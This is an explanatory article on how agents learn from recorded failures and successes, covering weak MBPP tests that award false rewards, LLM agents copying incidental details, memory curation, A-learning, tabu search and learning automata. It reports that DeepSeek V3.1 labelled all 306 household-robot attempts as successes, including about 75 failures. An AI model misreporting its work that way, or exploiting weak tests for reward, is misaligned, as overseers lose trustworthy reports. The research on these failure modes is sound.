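The experiment used 250 short programming tasks from MBPP, a benchmark with about three tests per task. Five training runs used these tests to calculate the reward. Five others used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task from MBPP+, an extension of MBPP. All ten runs lasted 400 steps and started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

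The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the models trained with them were only 0.20 points worse than the others on held-out tasks. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as an acceptable difference.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The shares for two other model families were about 45% and 63%.

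However, the share of false passes was already at its long-run level in the first few steps, and it stayed flat in two model families and declined in the third. The models had also produced the same wrong outputs before training. This is good evidence that false passes do not always lead to more false passes.

One likely reason the results differ from the arithmetic experiments is that the word "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic question, whereas a wrong program that passes one MBPP task is usually useless for the next. The models therefore had no single trick to learn on MBPP. They were small and trained only briefly, so Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

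Zhang also located the gaps before training, using little compute, by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with more such programs tended to give more false rewards later, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Copying incidental details

Even a real success can mislead an agent that repeats it, because the record includes details that had nothing to do with the result. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that could make this mistake. They had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, control a simulated robot directly, using camera images and measurements of the robot's position. After each training attempt, the model could rewrite its notes on the task. It then used the final notes, unchanged, in 510 test scenes.

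The robot failed in 93 of these scenes. In 41 of the failures, at least a quarter of its arm movements ended within 1 cm of a position stored in the notes. The model did this even though its instructions included a warning that positions measured in one scene were not commands for another.

These figures don't show that replaying positions caused the failures, because the robot also replayed them when it succeeded. Of the 41 failures, 27 came from seven tasks where the objects were always laid out the same way. In successful attempts at those tasks, a median of 76% of movements matched a stored position, compared with 3% when the model had no notes. Repeating positions is sensible when the layout doesn't change. When the layout did change, the median was only 11% in successful attempts on layouts the robot hadn't seen in training.

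In one of the seven tasks, the robot had to tighten a nut. In all 14 successes and all 6 failures, it placed more than half of its movements near positions stored in the notes. The stored positions from successful and stalled training attempts were only a few millimetres apart, and the model could not reliably tell which small differences mattered.

A task that involved putting pens in a holder had a different problem. In four of the seven training successes, the evaluator registered success while the robot was making a late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be in place. The model wrote that this adjustment might not have caused the success, but still recommended making one. With the model's notes, the robot succeeded in 5 of 20 test scenes, against 3 of 20 without them, so the notes may have helped slightly, but the robot still failed in most scenes. A failure record can be just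 as ambiguous, because an agent may not know which of its actions caused the failure.

### Agents that record their own success

An agent that judges its own work can fill its memory with failures recorded as successes. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz et al., 2026) used language models to control a simulated household robot. At the end of each task, the model wrote a report of what it had done and whether it judged the task a success. The system stored this report so the model could search for it later.

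In one task, the robot had to swap a mug and a cube, which meant putting one of them somewhere else first. DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 75.5% of 306 attempts but labelled all 306 as successes, including about 75 failures.

For these labels, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so *J* is 0 and a label of "success" carries no information. Avoidance can't help here, because an agent that never reports a failure has no recorded failures to avoid.

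Shaji and colleagues describe the overall effect of memory on success in later attempts as inconclusive. They compared success rates as the memory grew to as many as three reports. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 improved slightly, while Qwen3 Coder became slightly worse at the swapping task. The researchers suspect that mislabelled reports caused this decline, but they did not test that explanation.

### When successes are well checked

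If recorded successes are accurate, imitation is faster than avoiding failures because a recorded success identifies an action that works. In the earlier example with ten candidate fixes and a perfect checker, suppose the agent finds the right fix on its third attempt. The next time the same fault appears, an agent that imitates will use that fix and succeed. An agent that only avoids failures has excluded just two fixes, so if it chooses among the other eight with equal chances, it will succeed with probability 1/8.

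In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the checking matters. They studied three agents that retrieve records of similar past tasks and use them as examples. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans the path of a car, and one identifies attacks on a computer network. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents tended to produce an output similar to the stored output, even when the stored output was wrong.

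The researchers compared four rules for adding records to memory. The table gives the success rate of each agent in percent.

| Records added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model accepts | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

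All three agents did worse when every attempt was added than when none were, because they copied their own mistakes, though the difference was clear only for the first two. All three did best when only attempts that matched the known answer were added. When a language model checked the attempts instead, accuracy nearly doubled on health records, but driving was worse than with no additions. Xiong and colleagues did not test records labelled as failures, so their results show the value of checking successes but not whether imitating successes works better than avoiding failures.

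Even if records are strictly checked when stored, a true success can go out of date, and errors can return through the rules and summaries that an agent derives from its records, as Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) report in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

Notes also raised the success rate of Yao and colleagues' robot, from 46.7% to 81.7%. During training, the model received the benchmark evaluator's verdict on whether each attempt had succeeded. In a separate test on eight tasks, withholding this information lowered the success rate from 73.8% to 65.0%. Success fell from 95.0% to 77.5% on the four tasks with changing layouts and stayed at 52.5% on the four that required high precision. The notes contained lessons from failures as well as successes, so these gains are not evidence that imitating successes helps on its own.

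## Excluding recorded failures and actions that resemble them

The simplest way to use failure records is to keep an exclusion list. In each situation, the agent removes the actions that have already failed there, uses its ordinary policy to choose among the rest, and adds the chosen action to the list if it fails. This method leaves open what the agent should do once it has excluded every action, and whether a single failure should exclude an action that usually works.

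### A-learning: exclusion after one failure

*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) analyses a formal version of this method called *A-learning*. The agent receives no reward, and its only feedback is an *aversive signal*, such as a collision alarm, which is either on or off. It can't observe the full state of its surroundings, only *features* such as "wall ahead". The same action in the same state can have different results, and the agent can't predict which will occur.

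A-learning keeps a set *P* of permitted pairs, each made up of a feature and an action. At the start, *P* contains every possible pair. In each state, the agent may take any action that at least one visible feature permits. It removes pairs from *P* in two cases:

- The action triggers an aversive signal.
- The action leads to a *blocked* state, where no visible feature permits any action.

In both cases, the agent removes the pairs that link the action *a* to the features φ(*s*) of the state *s* in which it acted:

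*P* ← *P* \ (φ(*s*) × {*a*})

The task then restarts, but *P* keeps its changes.

Under the rule for blocked states, a failure can count against earlier actions. Suppose a delivery robot in a hall can take either a ramp or a lift, and it can tell the places apart. The ramp leads to an icy landing, where the robot falls whether it goes forward or back. After falling once each way, it has removed both actions for the landing. On the third trip, it reaches the landing, finds no permitted action and removes "ramp" for the hall, so it takes the lift from then on.

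Ameloot argues that estimating average rewards would be less dependable, and gives an example with two actions. One always earns +1. The other alternates between earning +5 for *n* uses and −10 for the next *n*. Ameloot simulated Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with *n* = 800 and a constant learning rate. The estimate for the risky action rose and fell with every change in reward, so the algorithm never settled on which action was better. A-learning treats the −10 as an aversive signal and permanently removes the risky action the first time that signal occurs.

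*P* must eventually stop changing, because A-learning only removes pairs and their number is finite. Each aversive signal removes at least one pair, so an agent with 20 features and 5 actions can receive at most 100 such signals. Ameloot also proves two results about the final set. Both rely on a *strategy*, a set of pairs that never leads to an aversive signal or leaves the agent without an action, whichever outcomes its actions happen to have.

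- If a strategy exists for a starting state, A-learning never removes any part of it. To remove the first pair, the agent would need an aversive signal, which a strategy never causes, or a blocked state. But the strategy always has an action for the next state, and that action would still be in *P*.
- If a starting state still has a permitted action once *P* has stopped changing, every later attempt from that state avoids aversive signals.

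The agent can't tell from these results when *P* has stopped changing. It may go a long time without a removal because it hasn't yet tried a dangerous action, or because the dangerous action rarely causes harm.

If every action fails occasionally, excluding those that have failed can leave the agent with nothing left to do. An algorithm that Matthias Heger published in 1994 handles this case better. It records the largest penalty that each action has ever led to and chooses the action for which this penalty is smallest, so it always has an action to choose.

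Avoiding harm also doesn't ensure that a robot achieves anything, since it can avoid falling on the landing by never leaving the hall. Ameloot addresses this by treating a missed deadline as an aversive signal. In one example, an agent on a grid has to reach a series of targets, each within a time limit. Its only inputs are the direction and distance to the target and the time left. Ameloot proves that a strategy exists for every such grid if the number of steps between any two points on the route is below the limit.

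The choice of features determines how widely a failure applies. If the icy landing's only feature were "indoors", one fall there would remove "forward" for that feature, and the robot could no longer go forward anywhere indoors unless another feature permitted it.

### How many failures justify an exclusion

A-learning permanently removes an action after any aversive signal, even a false one. If the checker makes random errors, the agent will eventually remove good actions too. A correct action with a 2% chance of false rejection on each attempt has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 attempts.

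The agent can instead wait until an action has failed too often for bad luck to be a plausible explanation. It then excludes the action only if

*f* − √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*) > θ

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *f* is the share that failed, θ is the highest failure rate the agent will tolerate, and δ is the risk of error it accepts. The square root term, from Hoeffding's inequality, allows for chance variation in *f*. Subtracting it from *f* gives a lower confidence bound on the true failure rate. If the attempts are independent and the true rate is constant, the probability that this bound exceeds the true rate is at most δ.

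With δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 1.224/√*n*. After a single failure, *f* is 1 and the bound is −0.224, so one failure is never enough. With θ = 0.5, five failures in a row give a bound of 0.453, which is too low, and six give 0.5003, which is just enough.

| Attempts | Failures needed to exclude the action (δ = 0.05, θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Cannot exclude it |
| 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 |
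| 100 | 63 |

This rule is cautious. An action that fails half the time has only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, already below the accepted 5%. However, the 5% applies to one action and one check. An agent with 100 actions has 100 chances to make a mistake, and checking after every attempt adds more. Dividing δ by 100 would account for the number of actions, but the agent would then need 16 failures in a row before excluding an action.

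The right value of θ depends on the checker. It should lie between the failure rate of right actions, *b*, and that of wrong actions, 1 − *a*. For a checker with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.02, these rates are 0.02 and 0.9, so a threshold of 0.5 is well clear of both. But 0.5 would be too low for a robot whose best grip fails 60% of the time, because the robot would eventually exclude every grip.

The harm from each failure also matters, since an agent shouldn't fall down a staircase six times before it excludes the action that caused the falls. With θ = 0.1, two failures in a row are enough to exclude an action. If the checker never rejects a right action, one failure is enough, and the agent doesn't need to allow for chance.

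### Tabu search: temporary exclusion

An agent can also limit the damage from a mistaken exclusion by letting it expire. *Tabu Search* (Glover, 1989) describes a search method that uses temporary bans in problems with too many solutions to try them all, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The search starts with one solution and changes it one move at a time.

A simple local search accepts only improvements, so it stops at a *local optimum*, a solution that is better than all its neighbours but perhaps not the best overall. Tabu search makes the best permitted move even if the result is worse, and it forbids reversing any of the last *t* moves. It also records the best solution found so far. The bans prevent the search from returning to solutions it has already tried. They are not records of failure, because a banned move may have worked well.

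Suppose an agent is trying to speed up a program by changing four on/off settings, A to D, one per move. The program takes 6 seconds with all four off. Turning on only A reduces this to 4 seconds, while turning on only B, C or D increases it to 7 or 8. With A already on, adding B raises the time to 7 seconds, adding C raises it to 8, and adding D raises it to 9.

A search that accepts only improvements stops after turning on A. A search that always moves to the best neighbour turns A off again, because 6 seconds is better than 7, 8 or 9. It then turns A back on and repeats these two moves forever.

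The next table shows tabu search with *t* = 3, which means the agent can't switch a setting again for three moves after changing it.

| Move | Settings on | Running time | Settings under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 6 s | None |
| 1 | A | 4 s | A |
| 2 | A, B | 7 s | A, B |
| 3 | A, B, C | 5 s | A, B, C |
| 4 | B, C | 2 s | A, B, C |

On the second move, the agent can't turn A off, so it accepts 7 seconds as the best remaining option. On the third, it can add C, which gives 5 seconds, or D, which gives 8, so it adds C. On the fourth, the only permitted move is to add D, which gives 6 seconds. But turning A off would give 2 seconds, better than any result so far, so the agent turns A off despite the ban.

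Glover calls the condition for such an exception an *aspiration level* and describes several versions. The version in this example, which lifts a ban to allow a new best result, seems to be the most common, according to *On the Value of Aspiration Criteria in Tabu Search*. Allowing no exceptions is perhaps the second most common choice, although Glover reported in 1986 that other versions gave better solutions.

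If the ban is too short, the search may return to earlier solutions, but a ban that is too long leaves the agent with few good moves. In the example, a ban of one or two moves would have led to the same 2-second result without an exception. Glover reported that a stable range of lengths prevented cycles and produced very good solutions, but had no theory to explain this. If the bans rule out every move, the agent lifts the oldest ones first.

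Glover also found it useful to ban more than the exact reversal of a move. In one of his examples, the search divides objects among several groups so that the total weight of each group is close to a target. After moving an object out of a group, the search forbids adding any object of the same weight to that group, because this would have the same effect as putting the original back. Such a ban takes little memory, but it can also rule out solutions that the search hasn't tried, which is one reason to allow exceptions.

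An exception for a new best result is risky when reports of success are unreliable. If settings B and C had made the program crash after 2 seconds, and the timer had recorded this as a completed run, the exception would have led the agent to a false pass. The agent should therefore confirm a new best result with a stricter check before it lifts the ban.

### Penalising behaviour that resembles failures

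A list of exact failed actions is of little use to a walking robot, because it almost never repeats a movement exactly. It needs to recognise what its failures have in common. AIhub's *Learning from failure to tackle extremely hard problems* (2025) argues that this is often possible, because in most tasks that require intelligence, failures follow patterns that distinguish them from successes. A system that learns these patterns can rule out some attempts before making them, which is especially valuable when each attempt is expensive, as in a clinical trial.

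Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, trained a neural network, called a *discriminator*, to compare the agent's behaviour with stored failures. They collected these failures by letting simulated robots act at random and having people with a basic understanding of each task evaluate the results. The discriminator learns to give a score *D* close to 0 for stored failures and close to 1 for the agent's current behaviour. At each step, the training program adds λ × log(*D*) to any reward from the task itself. With λ = 1, a score of 0.9 lowers the reward by 0.11, while a score of 0.1 lowers it by 2.30.

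This penalty is useful when the task rarely gives a reward, because the agent receives feedback at every step even if it never succeeds. The full method also adds a bonus for actions that, with the penalty included, seem better than the agent's average in the same state.

Wu and Cao tested the method on six simulated tasks, with ten runs per algorithm. The table compares their PPO-based version with plain PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and with the better of two methods that learn from expert demonstrations, GAIL and POfD. The figures are average total rewards, so higher is better.

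| Task | Plain PPO | Best method with expert demonstrations | PPO with failure discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged running) | 1,697 | 377 | 1,350 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | 2,413 | 3,571 | 3,488 |
| Walker2D (two-legged walking) | 3,123 | 3,366 | 4,944 |
| Humanoid (walking with a human-like body) | 559 | 3,018 | 5,595 |
| HumanoidStandup (standing up) | 125,179 | 93,214 | 94,601 |
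| Pendulum (balancing a pendulum) | −1,267 | −879 | −1,008 |

The discriminator was clearly the best of these methods for the two walking tasks, but plain PPO did better at running and standing up. On Pendulum, plain TRPO, another standard algorithm, beat every other method, scoring −177. Wu and Cao note that failures give limited information in simple environments. They also acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as a failure, and that tired or inexperienced evaluators may produce poor data.

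The method also uses any reward that the task provides, so it doesn't learn from failures alone. It needs this reward because the discriminator's "good" examples are whatever the agent is doing now. Once the agent's behaviour is very different from the stored failures, *D* is close to 1 everywhere, and the penalty can no longer help the agent choose between walking well and walking badly.

In UTSA's *Can robots “fail forward”?*, Yongcan Cao gives the example of a drone that has followed a route without finding its target. He explains that it should try something substantially different, such as another altitude, rather than repeat the route a few feet to the left or right. He also says that combining failures with demonstrations gives even better results.

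*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) trains a single discriminator to distinguish successful attempts from unsuccessful ones, and uses it to reward a robot for visiting the states and taking the actions typical of success. In simulated and real manipulation tasks, this led to much faster learning than rewarding only the final outcome. However, if some attempts were wrongly recorded as successes, the discriminator would learn to reward those too.

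Another approach compares results instead of actions. Suppose a robot sets out for point B but ends up at point C. Some forms of self-imitation relabel this as a successful trip to C and ignore the failure to reach B. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) also uses the trip as possible negative evidence for B. A neural network estimates whether B and C are close together, based on how quickly the robot has moved between similar states before. If they are far apart, training lowers the estimated chance that the robot's actions will lead to B. In tests with discrete and continuous actions, the method equalled or outperformed the leading alternatives that only relabel goals.

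### Retrieving similar failures from memory

A robot can also store each failure as a separate record and look up the relevant ones before it moves. A neural network may gradually forget failures that no longer appear in its training data, but a record stays available until the system deletes it.

Miao (2026) developed a system of this kind, Failure Episodic Memory Alert (FEMA), in *Learning From Failures*. When a fall or collision ends a robot's attempt early, FEMA stores the last few steps and how much reward the robot went on to earn after each one. Low rewards indicate the most dangerous moments.

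During later attempts, the robot chooses each action as follows:

1. The policy proposes several actions, usually 5 or 10.
2. FEMA searches its memory for states within a distance ε of the current one. A neural network first converts the states into a form in which this distance should reflect danger.
3. From the matches, FEMA keeps those that led to the lowest rewards.
4. It scores each proposed action as *D* − λρ, where *D* is the action's distance from those failures and ρ is a neural network's estimate of its risk.
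5. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

For example, with λ = 0.5, an action with a distance of 0.8 and a risk of 0.5 scores 0.55. Another with a distance of 1.0 and a risk of 1.2 scores 0.40, so the robot chooses the first even though it is closer to past failures. As with other forms of avoidance, the robot can choose only from the actions the policy proposes.

Miao combined FEMA with three reinforcement learning algorithms and tested each combination on four simulated robots. The table shows how much FEMA improved sample efficiency, which measures how little practice a robot needs to reach a given level of performance.

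| Algorithm | Humanoid | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant (four-legged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 33.6% | 61.9% | 45.0% | 17.5% |
| PPO | 2.0% | 44.5% | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| CrossQ | 48.7% | 47.4% | 51.0% | 8.3% |

The average improvement was 33.1%. FEMA also raised the best average reward in all 12 cases, although some of these differences were small compared with the variation between the five runs. FEMA helped the simulated humanoid avoid early falls, which gave it more practice at walking. Between 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, its attempts lasted an average of 829 steps out of a possible 1,000 with FEMA, compared with 431 with CrossQ alone.

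Miao also used FEMA to train a two-legged robot to climb stairs with 10 cm steps. The real robot reached the top in about 7 seconds. The version trained without FEMA performed so poorly when moved to a different simulator that Miao didn't test it on the physical robot, so there is no comparison on real stairs.

The distance ε sets how close an action must be to a recorded failure to count as a match. On the Hopper task, a value of 0.03 worked well. With 0.01, FEMA found few matches and the robot learned more slowly at first. With 0.50, it matched so many failures that the robot became too cautious, and its best reward was much lower. Using only the most dangerous matches also made the robot less overcautious.

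### When one failure changes the odds for other actions

Plain elimination assumes that ruling out one action doesn't change the ranking of the others. This can be wrong when several actions can fail for the same reason. Suppose a robot can place a box in one of two positions on the left or in one position on the right. A shelf has a 40% chance of blocking the left side, and otherwise both left positions work, so each has a 60% chance of success. The right position has a 50% chance, whether or not the shelf is there. If the robot tries one left position and fails, plain elimination has it try the other left position, which is now certain to fail, instead of the right position, which still has a 50% chance.

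In *Failure-aware Policy Learning for Self-assessable Robotics Tasks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained robots to revise their rankings of possible choices after a failure. A checker tests each choice before the robot acts on it, for instance by trying to plan a path without collisions, and the robot can make up to five choices. The researchers compared plain elimination with two neural networks that take the record of failed choices as an input. One uses *masking*, which suppresses features of the failed choices and so makes similar choices less likely. The other is a *recurrent network*, which carries information forward from one choice to the next.

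The researchers tested them on three tasks:

- **Image classification:** choosing the right label for a photograph from 1,000 options.
- **Object reorientation:** choosing one of 25 intermediate poses for an object that the robot has to put down and pick up again. There were 207 test cases.
- **Localisation:** finding the robot's position on a map from a scan of its surroundings. A choice counts as right if it falls within a square around the true position, and a smaller square demands more precision.

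| Task | Plain elimination | Masking | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 89.05% | 89.05% | 89.07% |
| Object reorientation | 81.64% | 86.96% | 89.37% |
| Localisation, 15 × 15 square | 84.23% | 94.53% | 85.02% |
| Localisation, 9 × 9 square | 83.72% | 89.99% | 83.57% |
| Localisation, 5 × 5 square | 78.44% | 84.79% | 63.82% |

Revising the ranking made almost no difference to image classification. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the weak correlation between labels, since knowing that a photograph doesn't show a violin gives little help in choosing among the other labels. The masking network also had the same settings as plain elimination in this task, so it had to produce the same result.

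The benefits were larger when choices were related. In object reorientation, the recurrent network succeeded more often than elimination, and its successes took fewer choices on average (1.61 against 2.05). In localisation with the largest square, elimination's successes took an average of 1.01 choices, which means it almost never recovered from a wrong first guess. Masking recovered more often because it moved away from the area around that guess.

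These results depend on the researchers' assumption that the checker makes no mistakes. The results were also weaker on two sets of real-world maps than on the simulated ones. Masking found the right position in only 12.67% and 7.84% of the real-world cases, although it still did better than elimination.

### When similar actions have different outcomes

Masking suppresses every action that resembles a failed one, so it can discard actions that would have worked. In object reorientation, the robot may fail to flip an object because its gripper would hit the table, but a very similar pose might leave just enough space for the gripper. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is why masking did worse than the recurrent network, which tended to try nearby poses next.

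In the most precise localisation task, the recurrent network was at a disadvantage because it kept choosing positions near its first mistake. Its success rate was almost 15 percentage points below that of plain elimination. So neither network gave resemblance to earlier failures the right weight in every task.

A program can go from wrong to right with an even smaller change. For example, the code for leap-year fix B may look almost the same as the code for the correct fix C. If B failed a new test and the agent then excluded all similar code, it would discard C as well. Comparing what the programs do would be safer than comparing their text, but only if the agent tests them on a year such as 2000, where B and C give different answers.

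Learning a better measure of similarity can help, but records of failures alone are poor data for learning one. FEMA learns to estimate risk only from failed attempts. If its memory contains a fall when the robot leaned forward 20 degrees, but no successful steps at 18 degrees, it has no direct evidence that 18 degrees is safe, and only attempts near the edge of the failure region can show where that edge is.

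An agent with a reliable checker can exclude the exact action that failed and give similar actions only a temporary or moderate penalty. It can then still try a similar action if the alternatives look worse, which limits the loss from penalizing a good action.

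## Learning rules that change only after a failure

An agent can learn from failures without keeping a list of them. The simplest way is to repeat one action until it fails and then switch to another. The agent has to remember only its current action and, unlike an agent with an exclusion list, it can never run out of options.

### Stay until it fails, then switch

Suppose a robot has two grips. Grip 1 fails at a rate *c*₁ of 20% and grip 2 at a rate *c*₂ of 60%, and each attempt is independent of the others. In the long run, the robot uses grip 1 for a share *p*₁ of its attempts and grip 2 for a share *p*₂.

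The robot must switch from grip 1 to grip 2 as often as it switches back, give or take one switch. It leaves grip 1 on a share *p*₁ × *c*₁ of all attempts and grip 2 on a share *p*₂ × *c*₂, so in the long run these are equal. Since *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to 1,

*p*₁ = *c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

Here the robot uses grip 1 on 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of its attempts. It fails on 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30% of all attempts, compared with 40% if it chose at random and 20% if it always used grip 1. More practice won't improve the failure rate, because the robot stores only which grip it is using.

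The next table shows what happens to the same robot when its feedback is unreliable.

| Feedback | Recorded failures, grip 1 | Recorded failures, grip 2 | Share of attempts with grip 1 | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% | 60% | 75% | 30% |
| Half of all failures pass unnoticed | 10% | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| 20% of successes count as failures | 36% | 68% | 65% | 34% |
| 90% of grip 2's failures pass unnoticed | 20% | 6% | 23% | 51% |

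Random false passes halve both recorded failure rates, so the formula gives the same share as before. The only drawback is that the robot takes twice as long to leave a grip, which matters if conditions change. False rejections do some harm because they fall mostly on the better grip, which has more successes to misjudge.

The last row differs because the false passes are concentrated on one action. When more than two-thirds of grip 2's failures go unnoticed, grip 2 appears to be the better grip, and when 90% do, the robot does worse than if it chose at random. The switching rule therefore tolerates random false passes, but not ones that favour a bad action.

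An agent can also wait for more than one failure before it switches actions. In a *Tsetlin automaton*, each action has a row of states. A success moves the agent deeper into the row and a failure moves it back towards the edge, where one more failure makes it switch. With one state per action, the automaton is the same as the switching rule. With two states per action, the robot would use grip 1 for 90% of its attempts if the feedback were accurate. Adding states makes the automaton more accurate but slower to learn, according to *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the XOR Operator* (2021).

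However, the extra states make successes matter, since each one can protect an action from a later failure. This makes concentrated false passes more harmful. With 90% of grip 2's failures unnoticed, a robot with two states per action would use grip 1 for only 8% of its attempts, instead of 23%.

### Reward-inaction and inaction-penalty

A *learning automaton* can also keep a probability for each action and adjust it after each outcome. Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata*, survey such rules. In the linear ones, the probability *p* of the action just taken changes as follows:

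- After a success, *p* becomes *p* + *u* × (1 − *p*).
- After a failure, *p* becomes (1 − *v*) × *p*.

With two actions, the other action gets the remaining probability. The *reward-penalty* scheme uses both changes. *Reward-inaction* sets *v* to zero and learns only by imitating successes, while *inaction-penalty* sets *u* to zero and learns only by avoiding failures.

Ünsal's *Stochastic Learning Automata* gives the usual standards for judging these learning schemes. A scheme is *expedient* if it fails less often in the long run than random choice. It is *optimal* if it ends up always choosing the best action, and *ε-optimal* if its settings can be chosen to bring its expected failure rate as close as desired to the best possible rate.

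Reward-inaction is ε-optimal when the failure rates stay constant. Narendra and Thathachar correct early reports that it was optimal, because the scheme can lock onto the wrong action. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% chance of using each grip, and *u* is 0.5. If its first three successes all come from grip 2, the probability of grip 2 rises to 75%, 87.5% and then 93.75%. Only a success with grip 1 can lower it, and the robot now tries grip 1 on just one attempt in 16.

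The chance that every success comes from grip 2 is about 12%. The robot can also lock onto grip 2 after a few successes with grip 1, so the total chance of locking onto grip 2 is higher. A smaller *u* reduces this risk but slows learning. *Solving Two Person Zero Sum Stochastic Games With Incomplete Information* (2021) notes that schemes of this type sometimes lock after relatively few steps.

If every action sometimes fails, inaction-penalty never settles permanently on one action, because each failure moves some probability to the alternatives. Oommen (1985), in *Absorbing and Ergodic Discretized Two Action Learning Automata*, proved that a two-action version whose probabilities can take only a fixed set of values is expedient in every environment. This version is also *ergodic*, which means that its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started.

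Narendra and Thathachar report that inaction-penalty is generally inferior to both reward-inaction and reward-penalty. The robot shows why. It uses grip 1 with probability *p*₁, each use fails with probability *c*₁, and each failure removes an amount proportional to *p*₁. The average loss is therefore proportional to *c*₁ × *p*₁². If *v* is small, the probabilities fluctuate around the point where the two grips lose equally:

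*c*₁ × *p*₁² = *c*₂ × *p*₂²

This gives *p*₁ ≈ 63%, compared with 75% for the switching rule, which is the same scheme with *v* = 1. The more the robot uses its better grip, the more penalties that grip receives, and its successes earn no reward to offset them.

Unreliable feedback can reverse the order of the schemes. The table shows the robot's true failure rate for small *u* and *v*, which are equal in the reward-penalty scheme.

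| Scheme | Accurate feedback | 90% of grip 2's failures unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-inaction | 20%, if it locks onto grip 1 | 60%, if it locks onto grip 2 |
| Reward-penalty | 30% | 51% |
| Inaction-penalty | 35% | 46% |
| Random choice | 40% | 40% |

Inaction-penalty performs best of the three learning schemes when the false passes are concentrated on the worse grip, but random choice would perform better. In both columns, ignoring successes mainly keeps the robot's choices closer to random.

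Changing conditions are another reason to avoid committing permanently to one action. Narendra and Thathachar point out that if the failure rates drift slowly, an ε-optimal scheme tends to settle on one action and lose the ability to switch. Reward-inaction is therefore the better choice when successes are accurately recorded and the best action stays the same.

### Weighted majority: cutting the weight of advisers that err

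A robot that uses grip 1 doesn't find out whether grip 2 would have worked. An agent can learn much faster if it can score every option each time, as when several advisers each give a yes-or-no forecast and the agent later learns the right answer.

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth designed the *weighted majority algorithm* for this situation. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1. The agent adds up the weights behind each answer and gives the answer with the larger total. It then halves the weight of every adviser that was wrong and leaves the others unchanged. Other versions cut the weights by a different factor.

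The algorithm has a guaranteed limit on mistakes, which follows from the total weight. Whenever the agent is wrong, advisers with at least half of the total weight were wrong too. Halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. With *n* advisers, the total after *M* mistakes by the agent is therefore at most *n* × (3/4)^*M*. If the best adviser has made *m* errors, its own weight is (1/2)^*m*, and the total can't be smaller than that. So

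(1/2)^*m* ≤ *n* × (3/4)^*M*

which gives

*M* ≤ (*m* + log₂ *n*) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 × (*m* + log₂ *n*)

If the best of 16 advisers makes 3 errors, the limit is 2.41 × (3 + 4) ≈ 16.9, so the agent makes at most 16 mistakes. With 1,024 advisers, the limit would be only 31. The proof doesn't assume that errors are random, so the limit holds for any sequence of questions.

Dropping advisers after their first error would work better if one of them never erred. The agent could then follow the majority of the remaining advisers and make at most log₂ 16 = 4 mistakes, because each mistake would eliminate at least half of them. But in the example even the best adviser errs three times, so dropping advisers could leave the agent with none, while halving their weights keeps the best one in the vote.

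The guarantee depends on accurate scoring. Suppose the checker misses every error one bad adviser makes, so that adviser keeps its weight of 1. Once each of the other 15 has four recorded errors, their combined weight is 15/16, so the bad adviser decides every vote. As with the two grips, the danger comes from false passes that always favour the same option.

### The Chialvo–Bak network

In *Learning from mistakes*, the physicists Dante Chialvo and Per Bak applied the same principle to a network of artificial neurons. They were responding to the theory, associated with the psychologist Donald Hebb, that learning strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together. They proposed that learning might instead work mainly by weakening the connections involved in mistakes.

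The simplest version has an input layer, a middle layer and an output layer. Every input neuron connects to every middle neuron, and every middle neuron to every output neuron. All the connections start with random strengths. The task is to connect each input to the right output, and training repeats four steps:

1. Activate one input neuron.
2. Pass the signal along its strongest connection to a middle neuron.
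3. Pass the signal along that neuron's strongest connection to an output neuron.
4. If the output is right, change nothing. If it is wrong, weaken the two connections that carried the signal.

Suppose one input connects to two middle neurons, A and B, each of which connects to outputs X and Y. The right output is Y, and each mistake weakens the connections involved by 0.3.

| Stage | Input→A | Input→B | A→X | A→Y | B→X | B→Y | Result |
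|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.5 | X through A, wrong |
| After one mistake | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.5 | X through B, wrong |
| After two mistakes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.5 | Y through A, right |

The network now gives the right answer, but the connection from A to Y is only slightly stronger than the one from A to X. If the right output changes to X, one more mistake lowers Input→A and A→Y to 0.3, and the signal goes through B to X. If the network had also added 0.3 to the successful connections after each of ten right answers, it would need 11 mistakes to make the same change.

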